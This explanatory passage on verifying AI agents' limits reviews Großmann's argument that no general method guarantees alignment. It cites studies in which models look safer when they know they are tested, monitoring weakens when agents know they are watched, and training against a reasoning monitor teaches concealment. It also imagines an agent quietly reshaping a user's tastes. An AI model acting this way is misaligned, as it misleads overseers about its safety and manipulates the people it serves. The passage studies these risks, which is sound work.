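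These incidents come from demanding technical tasks and tests meant to find failures, not from assistants that book concerts, so we can't infer from them how often agents break their limits in ordinary use. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, but he claims that no general procedure can guarantee them in open-ended use. He cites proofs that, for some kinds of system, no general method can check whether an alignment property holds for every possible input. These are worst-case results, so a developer may still be able to check a particular limit in a particular system.

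Testing also has weaknesses. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after training on descriptions of how evaluations work. This suggests that models can look safer than they are when they know they are being tested. In other work he cites, monitoring became less reliable when agents knew someone was watching, and training agents against a monitor of their written reasoning could teach them to conceal misbehaviour.

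The enjoyment goal would be harder to test than a limit on scope. An attack on another company's computers leaves records, and the victim complains. If an agent slowly taught Ruth to love the feed, the records would show that she accepted its recommendations for a year, and she would probably give the agent a good rating. A developer could catch the change only by recording, before the agent started work, what she enjoyed and which changes she was willing to accept.
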